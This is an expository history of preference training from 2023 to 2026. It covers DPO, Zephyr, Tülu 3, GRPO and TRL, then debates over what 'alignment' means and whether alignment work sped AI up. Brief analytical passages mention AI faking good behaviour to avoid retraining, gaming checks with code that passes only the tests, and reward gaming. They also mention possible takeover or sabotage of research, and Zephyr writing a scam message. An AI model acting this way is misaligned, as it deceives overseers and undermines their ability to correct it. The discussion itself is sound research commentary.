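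TRL, RL4LMs and trlX all came out before ChatGPT, so its release did not start this work. CarperAI and its partners were trying to reproduce InstructGPT, which few people outside the field had heard of. But ChatGPT brought in many more people. Hugging Face published an illustrated explanation of RLHF nine days after ChatGPT's release, and StackLLaMA, OpenAssistant's dataset and DeepSpeed-Chat all appeared in April 2023.

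## Direct preference optimization and the spread of alignment training, 2023–2026

In spring 2023, reinforcement learning was still the most troublesome step of RLHF. In May, a group at Stanford University found a way to leave it out. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a developer can train a language model directly on pairs of answers, using a loss much like the one for training a reward model, and in theory produce the same model RLHF aims for. On 8 August, Hugging Face published instructions for using DPO with Meta's Llama 2.

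### How DPO works

RLHF maximises the reward model's score minus β times the log-ratio between the model in training and the reference model. Earlier researchers had already worked out which model does this best:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best model's probability for an answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward, then divided by *Z(x)*. *Z(x)* is the sum of these products over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

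Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, one curt and one friendly. The reference model gives the curt answer 80% of the time and the friendly one 20%. The reward model scores them 0 and 0.1, and β is 0.1. Dividing each score by β and taking the exponential gives factors of 1 and about 2.72. Multiplying the reference probabilities by these factors gives 0.80 and about 0.54. Dividing each by their sum, about 1.34, gives the curt answer a probability of about 60% and the friendly one about 40%.

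A real prompt has far more possible answers than anyone could list, so *Z* is too expensive to calculate and the formula is hard to use directly. Developers had used PPO to approach the best model by trial and error instead. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round and asked for which reward a given model would be the best one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

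The reward is β times the log-ratio, plus a term that contains *Z* and depends on the prompt but not on the answer. The Bradley–Terry model predicts a person's choice from the difference between two scores, and both answers respond to the same prompt, so this term cancels. In the example, the log-ratios are about −0.30 for the curt answer and 0.70 for the friendly one. They differ by 1, so with β = 0.1 the rewards differ by 0.1.

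A developer can therefore put β times the log-ratios where the reward model's scores used to go. If *y_w* is the preferred answer and *y_l* the rejected one, the loss for the pair is

−log σ(β [log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))])

Suppose again that β is 0.1. Training has raised the log-ratio of the preferred answer to +2, making it about 7.4 times as likely as under the reference model, and lowered that of the rejected answer to −1, making it about 0.37 times as likely. The difference is 3, and multiplying by β gives 0.3. Since σ(0.3) is about 0.57, the loss is about 0.55. Before training, both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is about 0.69, which corresponds to giving each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. If training had instead moved the preferred answer's log-ratio to −1 and the rejected answer's to +2, the loss would be about 0.85.

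Each pair pushes the model toward the preferred answer and away from the rejected one. The push is proportional to the probability that the model assigns to the wrong choice, which is 0.43 in the first case and 0.57 in the reversed one, so pairs that the model already ranks confidently and correctly have little effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could ruin the model. They also proved, under mild assumptions, that for any Bradley–Terry reward model, some language model's log-ratios represent the same preferences, so the substitution loses nothing. This explains their paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*.

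DPO keeps two models in memory instead of up to four, and does not need to generate answers during training, which is slow. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO was better than PPO at controlling the sentiment of a text, and at least as good at summarising and at answering single questions. These models were far smaller than the largest InstructGPT, so the tests did not show whether DPO would work at commercial scale.

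### Zephyr

The best-known early demonstration came five months later from Hugging Face's H4 team, whose name stands for "Helpful, Honest, Harmless, Huggy". *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) described a chatbot with 7 billion parameters. The team built it with TRL from Mistral 7B, an openly available base model, and used no human judgements of its answers:

1. **Imitation.** The model learned from UltraChat, a collection of 1.47 million conversations that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had written. The first attempt misused capital letters and began answers with "I don't have personal experiences", even when someone asked how to clean a car. The team corrected the capitals and cut the data to about 200,000 conversations.
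2. **Preferences.** UltraFeedback, another public dataset, had 64,000 prompts with four answers each, which GPT-4 had scored. The team took the best-scoring answer as the preferred one and picked one of the other three at random as the rejected one.
3. **DPO.** The model went through these pairs three times, with β set to 0.1.

A training run typically took two to four hours on 16 A100s. At about $4 per GPU-hour, the cloud price Microsoft's DeepSpeed team had quoted that April, a run would have cost roughly $130 to $260, excluding the cost of producing the data and of other runs.

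The team used two conversation tests judged by GPT-4. MT-Bench scores answers from 1 to 10, and AlpacaEval measures how often GPT-4 prefers the model's answer to one from an older OpenAI model.

| Model | Parameters | Preference training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 7 billion | DPO | 7.34 | 90.6% |
| Xwin-LM | 7 billion | PPO | 6.19 | 87.8% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 70 billion | RLHF | 6.86 | 92.7% |
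| GPT-3.5 Turbo | undisclosed | RLHF | 7.94 | 89.4% |
| GPT-4 | undisclosed | RLHF | 8.99 | 95.3% |

Zephyr scored higher on MT-Bench than a Meta model ten times its size, but the models also had different starting points and data, so this comparison can't show how much DPO contributed. A cleaner test compared versions of Zephyr. The version trained only by imitation scored 6.64, and adding a round of DPO raised this to 7.00. Adding a round of imitation on the preferred answers instead lowered the score from 6.64 to 6.19, so the model trained with DPO seems to have learned something from the rejected answers too. Tunstall and colleagues described a large improvement on both MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, but the AlpacaEval score rose only from 85.7% to 86.1%, well within the margin of error. DPO without prior imitation did very badly, partly because the model kept writing the markers that separate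 speakers' turns.

GPT-4 had also scored Zephyr's training data, and the team acknowledged that GPT-4 tends to favour long answers and models that learned from it. Zephyr was much weaker at mathematics and programming than its conversation scores suggest. It solved about 13% of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

Tunstall and colleagues said they were mainly concerned with helpfulness and had not considered whether Zephyr produced harmful output. When they asked it to write a scam text message, it wrote one that asked for bank details, then added that the message was for educational purposes. On the model's page, Hugging Face said that removing the "in-built alignment" of the training data had improved its MT-Bench score and made it more helpful, but also more likely to write "problematic text" on request. The paper still called Zephyr "an aligned version of Mistral-7B", using "aligned"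 in a different sense, to mean able to do what a user wants.

### The Alignment Handbook

On 10 November 2023, the same team released the code for Zephyr in Hugging Face's *The Alignment Handbook*, a free collection of "robust recipes to align language models with human and AI preferences". According to the handbook, most people had not heard of RLHF a year earlier, and there were still few public resources on what data to collect or what to measure. Each recipe was a short file that gave general scripts all the settings for one training run. The release also included 10,000 human-written requests and answers.

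The handbook was written for people who wanted to build chatbots. For example, a programmer at an insurance company who wanted a model to answer customers briefly and politely could replace Zephyr's data with her own pairs of good and bad replies and run the scripts. She would then have aligned a model, in the handbook's sense. The code installs as a package called `alignment`, so she might type the word often. No one has measured how many people learned the word this way, but those who did would have had no reason to connect it with Bostrom or MIRI.

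Safety was still one of the handbook's purposes. It cited InstructGPT and Llama 2 as evidence that training on preferences improves both helpfulness and safety. In February 2024 the team added a recipe, based on Anthropic's Constitutional AI, that developers could use to make an open model refuse harmful requests. The same scripts could train a model for helpfulness or safety, depending on the pairs of answers a developer supplied.

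Textbooks presented DPO in similar terms. Xiao and Zhu introduce it as "an alternative alignment method" that avoids the difficulty of training a reliable reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits it with making training much simpler and more stable.

### Weaknesses of training on fixed pairs

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. With β at 0.1, log-ratios of −3 and −6 give the same loss of 0.55 as +2 and −1, although in the first case the model has become less likely to give either answer. This happened to Zephyr, which was also trained with a β of 0.1. In its training log, β times the log-ratio on held-out pairs ended at an average of −4.5 for preferred answers and −8.3 for rejected ones. The log-ratio of the preferred answers was therefore about −45, which would make each token in a 300-token answer about 14% less likely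 on average.

Since probabilities add up to 1, the model must have become more likely to write other answers, which nobody had compared. GPT-4 evidently rated Zephyr's answers highly, but the loss doesn't guarantee that such answers will be good. The same pattern appeared in *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora*, which was trained with LoRA to reduce computing needs. It ranked 74% of the test pairs correctly, with a loss of 0.547, and its implicit rewards were negative for both preferred and rejected answers.

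DPO can also memorise its data. After one pass, Zephyr ranked every training pair correctly. On held-out pairs, the loss fell to about 0.50 early on, then rose to 0.75, worse than the 0.69 of a model with no preference training. The model still ranked 78% of those pairs correctly, so the high loss came from confident mistakes. Yet its benchmark scores kept improving, which surprised the team. The loss was a poor guide to the quality of the answers, and the main alternative was a test marked by GPT-4.

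A more basic problem is that the pairs are fixed before training starts. RLHF's reward model scores whatever the model writes as it learns, while DPO uses only the answers in the dataset, often written by other models. Song explains that the model then trains on answers it would be unlikely to write itself. The two methods have the same goal, but they can produce different results when data is limited. The Atari experiments of 2017 had a related problem when comparisons were collected only at the start. Developers can generate new pairs with the current model and repeat the process, but this again requires computation to generate answers.

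Song also notes that AI judges, which now often replace people, tend to favour longer answers, the first of two options, and the output of models from their own family. Preference methods, including DPO, can also make a model keep giving variations on one approved answer.

Researchers soon proposed many variants of DPO. KTO, for example, can learn from single answers marked good or bad instead of pairs, and ORPO combines imitation and preference training in one stage. Hugging Face compared DPO with two alternatives in January 2024, and that April it used ORPO to train a Zephyr model with 141 billion parameters.

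### Tülu 3 and answers that a program can check

Nathan Lambert, who had worked on Zephyr, later led a larger open project at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. When *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) appeared in November 2024, none of the top 50 models in a popular public ranking of chatbots had released its post-training data. The institute started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and published all its post-training data, the code, the tests and models of up to 405 billion parameters.

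The procedure began with imitation and then used DPO, with pairs that set Tülu's own answers against those of other models. This dealt with part of the fixed-data problem. The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answer, for example by comparing the result of a mathematical problem with the known solution. The model earns a reward only if the answer passes. The largest model's scores after each stage were as follows:

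| Test | Imitation | DPO | Checkable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 93.6 | 94.2 | 95.5 |
| Safety (average of six tests) | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |

DPO made the model far better at conversation, but somewhat worse at difficult mathematics and slightly worse on safety. The last stage of training more than recovered the loss in mathematics and recovered about half of the loss in safety. These results show that a stage many developers call alignment need not improve safety, but the safety differences are small and come from one model, so they don't show that DPO generally makes models less safe. Lambert and colleagues treated safety as one of several core skills, alongside mathematics and programming. They kept some tests unseen until the end to check for overfitting,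 but none of these tests measured safety.

A program that checks sums does not give higher scores to long or flattering answers, so it avoids some of the problems with reward models. It cannot grade a letter of condolence, which has no correct answer. A model may also produce answers that pass the check without being right, such as code that works only on the examples in the test.

In 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which reduced the computation needed for this kind of training by replacing PPO's critic with an average. The model answers the same question several times, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average for the group. Suppose the model gets a problem right in three of eight tries, earning 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. The average is 0.375, so each correct answer is 0.625 above it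 and each wrong one is 0.375 below. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, the rewards are the same and the model learns nothing from them, so the problems have to be neither too easy nor too hard.

DeepSeek used GRPO to train R1, which it released in January 2025. R1 writes out long chains of reasoning before answering, and it drew wide attention because it was nearly as capable as the best American models of the time. On 28 January Hugging Face announced Open-R1, a project to reproduce R1 with fully open data and code. TRL users quickly became interested in GRPO. By about August 2025 they had filed 101 problem reports and questions under GRPO, compared with 22 under PPO, though bugs in the newer code may partly explain the difference.

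### From "alignment" to "post-training"

Much of this work no longer had an obvious connection with preferences. Rewarding a model for correct answers to math problems makes it more capable, but few people would call that teaching it human values. Tülu 3 called the whole procedure "post-training". In July 2025 Hugging Face used the same word for the newest recipe in *The Alignment Handbook*, although the collection kept its name.

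Hugging Face also changed how it described TRL. *TRL v1.0* (2026), published at the end of March, announced the first version with a firm promise of stability and called it a "post-training library". The announcement uses the word "aligned" only to describe two pieces of code that closely resemble each other. The library now had more than 75 training methods, and Hugging Face divided its history into three periods, in which developers relied first on PPO, then on methods like DPO, and then on checkable rewards. Reward models had seemed essential in the first period and optional in the second, and returned in the third as programs that check answers. TRL had begun as a tool for PPO, but its documentation now listed PPO as experimental and included DPO and GRPO among the stable methods.

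Other libraries specialised in larger training runs. OpenRLHF spreads the work across many machines and supports PPO, GRPO and DPO. Developers tested another library, veRL, on a model with 671 billion parameters. Both need more complex hardware and software than TRL, which can run on a single GPU.

The older term "alignment" remained in use alongside "post-training". Hugging Face published a guide to "Vision Language Model Alignment" in August 2025. Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* has been described in both terms. Its publisher says it gives engineers a "practical foothold in AI model alignment", while Edward Beeching, one of Lambert's colleagues on Zephyr, recommends it as a guide to "the modern post-training stack". The book lists "alignment", in quotation marks, among the method's early uses, next to summarising and following instructions.

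### Who used the tools

Hugging Face's TRL library had about 1.67 million downloads a month around August 2025 and 3 million by March 2026. One team can account for thousands of these downloads, because companies often set up their computers to download a fresh copy for every test or training run. Unsloth and Axolotl, two popular training tools built on TRL, also install it automatically. Hugging Face says TRL's full reach is hard to measure because most of its use is private.

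Download counts are a poor guide to the number of users, as a comparison with other measures shows. On GitHub, the website where developers share code, people can star projects. When TRL v1 came out, it had 17,800 stars, veRL had 20,200 and OpenRLHF had 9,200. But TRL's monthly downloads were about 30 times veRL's and more than 800 times OpenRLHF's. Another library, LLaMA-Factory, had 69,000 stars and only 25,600 downloads a month. *The Alignment Handbook* had more than 5,300 stars and 137 downloads in a month, probably because people following its instructions copied the code straight from GitHub.

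Contributions to the code are better evidence, because each one is usually made by a person. By about August 2025, 404 people had proposed changes to TRL, 270 of them in the previous year. This is a substantial community for such a specialised tool, but four of the library's listed authors had proposed 42% of the changes.

Published models show that people can use the methods, but a count of them would include failed experiments and near-copies. The page for *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora*, for example, gives detailed training results but has only "More information needed" under the model's description and intended uses.

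The range of organizations that worked on DPO is the clearest sign of wider participation in alignment research. University researchers invented the method, a company that hosts other people's models made it popular, and a non-profit laboratory published one of the most complete recipes. According to Hugging Face, Meta then used DPO to train Llama 3, adopting a method from outside the large companies. The *Zephyr* paper appeared at a new conference on language modelling in 2024 (European Open Source AI Index, 2026).

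These groups still relied on companies with far more money. Zephyr used a base model from Mistral, conversations from GPT-3.5 and scores from GPT-4, and Tülu 3 used Meta's base models. According to the index, Zephyr's datasets came under a mixture of licences, which can limit how others use them.

These figures don't establish that the tools caused more people to take up alignment training. ChatGPT created enormous demand for chatbots in the same years, and Meta and Mistral gave away base models worth training. Downloads would have risen whether the tools drew people in or people who already wanted to train chatbots picked the most convenient software. Zephyr's quick development suggests that DPO removed an obstacle, since StackLLaMA had taken many failed PPO runs a few months earlier, but Zephyr also had a better base model and better data. TRL's download figures also don't separate commercial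 uses, such as an insurance company training a politer chatbot, from research on how to stop models from deceiving people.

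## The dispute over what alignment now means and whether it serves safety

People who train chatbots to be more polite and people who study deception in AI models can both say they work on alignment. Some critics think this broad use of the term makes AI look safer than it is. Others make the more serious charge that alignment researchers sped up the development of the systems they were worried about.

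### Two uses of one word

Alignment in the older sense means getting an AI system to want what people want, while in the newer sense it means getting a language model to do what its users ask. As David Krueger points out in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, a system that wants the right thing may still fail because it doesn't know how to achieve it. A system might also do everything its users ask without wanting what they want, for example to avoid retraining, and stop when that reason no longer applies.

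Both meanings are in use today. Xiao and Zhu's textbook treats alignment as a stage of training. Its chapter on the subject runs to about 50 pages, and its preface lists "aligned" between "fine-tuned" and "prompted".

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, uses "alignment" in the older sense. It means keeping the goals and behaviour of "highly capable systems" acceptably compatible with human values, even in the worst case or when someone is trying to make the system misbehave. A researcher succeeds by showing that certain failures will not happen, which is much harder than showing that a model can do something. Most machine learning researchers would consider a chatbot excellent if it answered acceptably 99.9% of the time, but Navaie is concerned with the other 0.1% because it might include a catastrophe.

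### How the newer use can make AI look safer

Krueger argues that when a company calls its model very aligned, listeners can't tell whether the company is also claiming to have good evidence that the training worked. He believes developers can't provide such evidence. In the textbook's sense of "aligned", the description would be true of any model that had gone through the training, whatever it had learned.

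Krueger lists several related mistakes that he says all make the state of AI safety look better than it is. People speak of a model as simply aligned or not, although every model misbehaves sometimes and nobody knows how much misbehaviour is tolerable. They treat good results with tools that wait for instructions as evidence about agents that act on their own. They expect current methods to keep working on far more intelligent systems, which may be able to fake good behaviour and may have been designed by other AI systems. They also assume that aligned AI guarantees a good outcome, though a company could align its AI with its own profits at everyone else's expense.

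He doesn't show how many people make them, and the newer use of the word does not cause all of them. By his own account, people worried about extinction often assumed that "solving alignment" was all the world needed, and going back to the older meaning would not correct that assumption.

There is some evidence that common ways of measuring alignment hide failures. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, count both instruction following and preference training as alignment, and accept that these have improved models' ordinary behaviour. They object that developers usually combine different values into one score:

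R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

Each *r* is an answer's score for one value, such as helpfulness or safety, and each *w* is the weight given to that value. If helpfulness and safety each have a weight of 0.5, an answer that scores 10 for helpfulness and 2 for safety gets a total of 6, while one that scores 5 for helpfulness and 6 for safety gets 5.5. Training then favours the first answer, and nobody can see from the total that it is much less safe.

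To show what such scores can miss, Bao and colleagues put together 91 requests in which values conflict, the people affected disagree, or the model lacks information it needs. One example is a hospital official who wants a quick briefing for the board about a suspected data leak, when it isn't clear what leaked or who may see it. Four models gave 364 answers. By the researchers' criteria, only 13.7% handled the difficulty properly, and 27.2% did so at least partly. Some of the failures looked cautious or precise, so they might have passed an ordinary test. The requests were artificial and deliberately difficult, so these percentages don't show how often models fail in normal use.

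### The case for working on real systems

In his essay *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, blames alignment researchers for speeding up AI. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on scalable oversight, defended practical alignment work in a long comment on the essay.

Marks thinks researchers are poor at recognising progress by argument alone, and that trying an idea on a real model is a good way to find out whether it has merit. He also thinks they should try simple methods first. Ngo had criticised Christiano for working on RLHF as a stepping stone to something better, such as debate, in which AI systems argue and a person judges. Marks replied that if a team skipped RLHF and got good results from debate, it would not know whether the arguing had helped or whether any training on human judgements would have done as well.

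RLHF research did turn up failures early, when they did little harm. By 2020, experiments with games and summaries had shown that a model can keep gaining reward while its real performance gets worse. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, said he was happy that the researchers working on summaries had realised that their method "breaks down if you load it too much" and had then measured how much. When a commenter brought this up, Ngo called it surprising and useful, and said it might shift him a little towards seeing RLHF as a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight.

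Marks also argued that the present situation could be much worse, because current models could do a lot of damage but mostly don't, and they write out something like their reasoning in words that people can monitor. He hopes to continue in the same way with each new generation, which would require each AI system to be safe enough not to seize control or sabotage the research, and capable enough to help make its successor safe.

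Ngo accepted that many things had gone better than expected, but credited most of this to luck. He objected that nobody can reliably tell how close a system is to taking over, so the plan would appear to work until it failed. This is a version of Krueger's assurance problem. Experiments on current models are good at revealing faults that show up in use, but they are much weaker evidence about a system that can hide its faults.

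Another commenter argued that companies will eventually fix any obvious fault in their products, even without help from people worried about extinction, so those people would do more good working on problems that nobody will pay to solve. Someone replied that a company may start spending money on a problem long before the world is willing to stop and wait for a solution. If so, work on commercially obvious problems could still matter, because there might not be time to do it later.

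### The charge that alignment work sped up AI

Jessica Dai, a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley, makes a milder version of the charge in *The Artificiality of Alignment*. She argues that alignment work often turns into "product development in disguise" and compares RLHF to the focus groups that companies use to design and market products. She thinks RLHF mainly teaches a chatbot to sound good. When she asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M, neither used a slur, but both produced a stereotype, a shy and studious student named Mei.

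Dai finds it too coincidental that the main directions of the research are so well suited to building better products, though she doesn't want the research to stop. Marks gives an innocent explanation: many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults, so almost any progress on alignment will help sell them. A method's profitability is therefore poor evidence that it doesn't improve safety, though it gives companies some reason to use the method either way.

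*What just happened?* goes further and argues that alignment researchers did much of the work that made AI so capable. At OpenAI, Dario Amodei pushed for larger language models, partly so people could have meaningful conversations with them about human values. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher there, recalled that the team struggled to get models to obey instructions and then decided to "just make the language models stronger".

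In 2021 OpenAI was developing WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. Several alignment researchers joined the project, and one argument for it was that a model would be more honest if it could look things up. According to Ngo, ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, and a researcher from the team described it to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". A commenter who had been on OpenAI's reinforcement-learning team remembered telling the people involved that the honesty argument was obviously bad.

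Irving later moved to DeepMind, whose leaders doubted that text alone could make a system generally intelligent. In 2020 he and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and he then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Anthropic's first alignment paper described building a general-purpose assistant as a way to work on alignment directly. Ngo calls this absurd because, in his view, the company was creating the kind of system it then set out to align.

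By 2022, alignment researchers had therefore helped to build chatbots at all three companies. Ngo uses this against the common defence that someone else would have built them anyway, since the most likely alternative was another group that said it was motivated by alignment. His argument works better against the researchers as a group than against any one of them, because a general refusal to help could have changed a great deal even if one person's refusal would have changed very little.

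Ngo saw some of these events himself, but he also relies on memory, on what colleagues told him and on two books about the AI companies. He originally wrote that Amodei was unwilling to hold back a paper on how language models improve with scale, but withdrew the claim after readers told him that OpenAI had delayed the paper for about six months. Christiano also told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2, contrary to one of the books.

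Ngo's main complaint is that researchers kept finding safety reasons for work they wanted to do anyway, and that colleagues were too reluctant to challenge them. He doesn't claim to know that faster progress has been bad for the world. Such motives are hard to prove, and one commenter thought that honest disagreement explained more. For example, someone who expects AI systems to do most of the alignment research will naturally worry less about making them more capable.

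### Christiano's defence of RLHF research

*What just happened?* quotes Christiano's published defence of his work on RLHF. He thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it "via supervised learning on good dialogs", meaning that it learned by imitating good conversations. He also argues that avoiding RLHF would have created an overhang, a store of unused potential that developers could later exploit very quickly. People would have underestimated AI for longer, so progress would have been slower at first, then faster and more abrupt once they realised their mistake.

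He applies the same reasoning to money, and would rather training runs for transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion. If nobody can afford to spend more than $100 billion on a run, spending can still grow a hundredfold from $1 billion, perhaps within a few years, but only tenfold from $10 billion, which leaves less room for a sudden jump.

Ngo objects that people made this argument for whichever part of AI progress they wanted to speed up, and assumed that something else would slow progress later. Some applied it to algorithms, others to investment or to public understanding of AI. If safety researchers help speed up all of these, very little is left to slow progress. The best remaining candidate was the supply of computer chips, but companies are now spending enormous sums to increase it. Many safety researchers also take seriously the idea that AI systems could soon improve themselves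 very rapidly through better software, without more chips.

One commenter replied that Ngo had misread the argument, which was that progress would be slower once AI reached a dangerous level, when researchers most need time, not that it would be slower by a given date. If AI reaches that level earlier, there are fewer chips to run it on, so even improvement through software alone should take longer. Another commenter thought this argument had become less convincing, because rapid self-improvement now seems likely to begin just as spending on chips is rising fastest. Which commenter is right depends on how fast the last stages of development are, which can only be forecast for now.

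Christiano has also argued that language models are a safer route to advanced AI than the alternatives, and Marks agrees. One alternative was the kind of agent DeepMind had concentrated on, which learns by reinforcement in game-like worlds. Ngo answers that people who were afraid of reinforcement learning should have been very reluctant to add it to language models, which is what RLHF does. But RLHF adds it to a model that has already learned from human writing, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point, so a person could prefer such a model to an agent trained by reinforcement from the start without being inconsistent.

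### Would ChatGPT have had the same effect without RLHF?

If imitation alone would have been enough, Christiano and his colleagues bear much less responsibility, and deserve less credit, for the boom that followed ChatGPT. But ChatGPT would still have been a product of alignment in the textbook's sense, since Xiao and Zhu's chapter includes training on demonstrations.

Ngo argues against Christiano by citing OpenAI's finding that contractors preferred the smallest InstructGPT to a GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. He adds in brackets that this GPT-3 had been trained with supervised fine-tuning, citing the main chart in the InstructGPT paper. He misreads the chart, in which the fine-tuned GPT-3 is a separate model used as the baseline. The finding therefore compares a model trained with both demonstrations and RLHF to one trained with neither, so it cannot show how much RLHF added.

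Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organisation METR, criticised the comparison for a different reason. She suggested that InstructGPT was probably fitted too closely to the contractors whose judgements it was trained on. Ngo conceded that this could bring the apparent hundredfold advantage in size "a long way down". He still thought it suspicious that Christiano's defence did not discuss the InstructGPT result, though the omission is less suspicious if that result did not compare RLHF with supervised training.

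Ngo's other evidence has similar problems. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, said of Sparrow that "you needed RLHF to build a real chatbot", but he was comparing Sparrow with raw networks that were not very compelling to talk to. Ngo also mentions Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, which he says had no RLHF and gave "fairly unhinged" answers. Sydney differed from ChatGPT in other ways too, so it's unclear how much of its behaviour was due to the missing RLHF.

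Experiments that compare imitation with preference training are more useful. Models did clearly better with preference training than with imitation alone in both OpenAI's work on summaries and the Allen Institute's conversation tests of Tülu 3. ChatGPT would therefore probably have been a worse chatbot if it had been trained only by imitation, although part of the measured advantage may come from judges who like longer answers.

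However, Christiano's claim is about ChatGPT's effect on the world, and a somewhat worse chatbot might still have amazed people who had never used one. OpenAI could also have paid for more and better demonstrations. No experiment has tested how good a free chatbot had to be in November 2022 to attract millions of users. Someone else might also have soon released a better one. According to one commenter, Amodei said in an interview that Anthropic had a usable version of Claude before ChatGPT came out and held it back for fear of accelerating a race.

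The experiments support Ngo's view that RLHF made chatbots noticeably better, but they do not show that the boom depended on it. Ngo says he isn't confident about what would have happened otherwise.

### Whether safety tests measure capability

If the same work improves both safety and capability, a rising score on a safety test may only mean that models have become more capable. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper, measured how strongly safety tests correlate with general capabilities. According to a co-author's comment on *What just happened?*, about half of the tests were highly correlated with general capability, including tests of alignment with human preferences.

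A high correlation means that models rank in much the same order on the safety test as they do on general ability. A company could then train a larger model with no new safety research and report the higher score as progress on safety. Researchers might do this in good faith. The paper recommended that anyone proposing a safety test report its correlation with capabilities, instead of relying on a verbal argument that the test is relevant to safety.

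A test that correlates with capability can still measure something useful. A model that knows more will make fewer false statements, and its users benefit whatever the cause. But if the score would rise anyway as models improve, it is little evidence of whether safety research is working. The other half of the tests were not highly correlated with capability, so the paper doesn't show that safety and capability are the same thing. Another commenter asked whether the findings hold for models from 2025 and 2026, which are much more capable than those available when the paper came out.

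### Who checks the results

Krueger's worry about assurance would be less pressing if people other than a method's developers regularly checked whether it worked. Navaie looked for such checks in a pilot study of ten alignment papers: four on RLHF, three on red teaming and safety evaluation, two on the internal workings of models, and one on robustness. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim.

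With so few papers, the true rate is very uncertain. When a sample of *n* papers contains no cases, the upper end of the 95% interval that Navaie used is

z² / (n + z²)

where *z* is 1.96. For ten papers this gives 3.84/13.84, or 27.8%. Even if one alignment paper in ten included an independent check, a random sample of ten would contain none about 35% of the time. The result suggests that such checks are not common, but it cannot distinguish a field where they are unusual from one where they hardly exist.

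The measure also misses later checks, because a paper can't cite a replication that hasn't been done yet. The 2024 reproduction of OpenAI's results on summaries, for example, would not count in favour of the original paper. Navaie coded all ten papers alone, although the code of research practice Navaie is proposing includes independent verification. Nor did Navaie's pilot compare the ten with other machine-learning papers, which may do no better.

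Nine of the ten papers did, however, discuss their own limitations or remaining risks in some depth. Only four reported worst-case or adversarial results, although Navaie considers the worst case central to alignment. The full study will cover at least 30 papers and include a second coder from outside.

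## Public warnings, government institutes and research funding, 2023–2026

By early 2023 millions of people had used ChatGPT, and newspapers and parliaments were debating whether AI might escape human control. In March the Future of Life Institute, which had awarded the first big round of safety grants in 2015, published an open letter warning of "an out-of-control race to develop and deploy ever more powerful digital minds" and calling for a six-month pause in developing the largest AI models. More than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio. Few of the signatures came from the leading laboratories, as Roose (2023) noted in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, and none of those laboratories paused development.

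Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, saying he wanted to speak more freely about the harm AI might do. David Krueger recalls that Hinton had played down the danger a decade earlier. Researchers who had dismissed Nick Bostrom because he was a philosopher could not easily dismiss Hinton for the same reason.

### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a 22-word statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and led AI research at Meta, did not sign.

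The text accompanying the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* said that experts could find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the list of signatories would let them see how many others shared that concern. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had worried only in private until then. He kept it short so that people who disagreed about the details could all sign, and said that listing 30 possible remedies would have diluted the message.

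The 2023 statement on extinction risk was a single sentence, and DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that it didn't say what the dangers were, how to reduce them or who should do it. A signer might have thought extinction very unlikely but still worth preventing. Even so, the signatures meant more than those on the Puerto Rico letter of 2015, because the new statement named extinction, while someone who only wanted reliable software could have signed the earlier letter.

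Some sceptics told Roose that the technology was too immature to pose an existential threat, and that bias and wrong answers mattered more. Others thought such warnings were good for business because calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. In the Overthink podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed, a researcher who studies the AI safety community, cited the computer scientist Timnit Gebru's view that even people who want to stop AI altogether add to the hype by describing it as so powerful. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* calls the companies' version of this "safety-washing", in which executives warn of catastrophe, then present themselves as the responsible people who must build the technology before somebody worse does.

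The charge fits the executives better than the academics. Bengio and Russell were not selling a chatbot, and Hinton had just resigned from a company that was. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate for regulation that month, but he also threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe over its proposed AI rules, then partly withdrew the threat. Neither action proves whether he believed the warnings, since a person can believe a warning and also profit from it.

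### Bletchley and the two institutes

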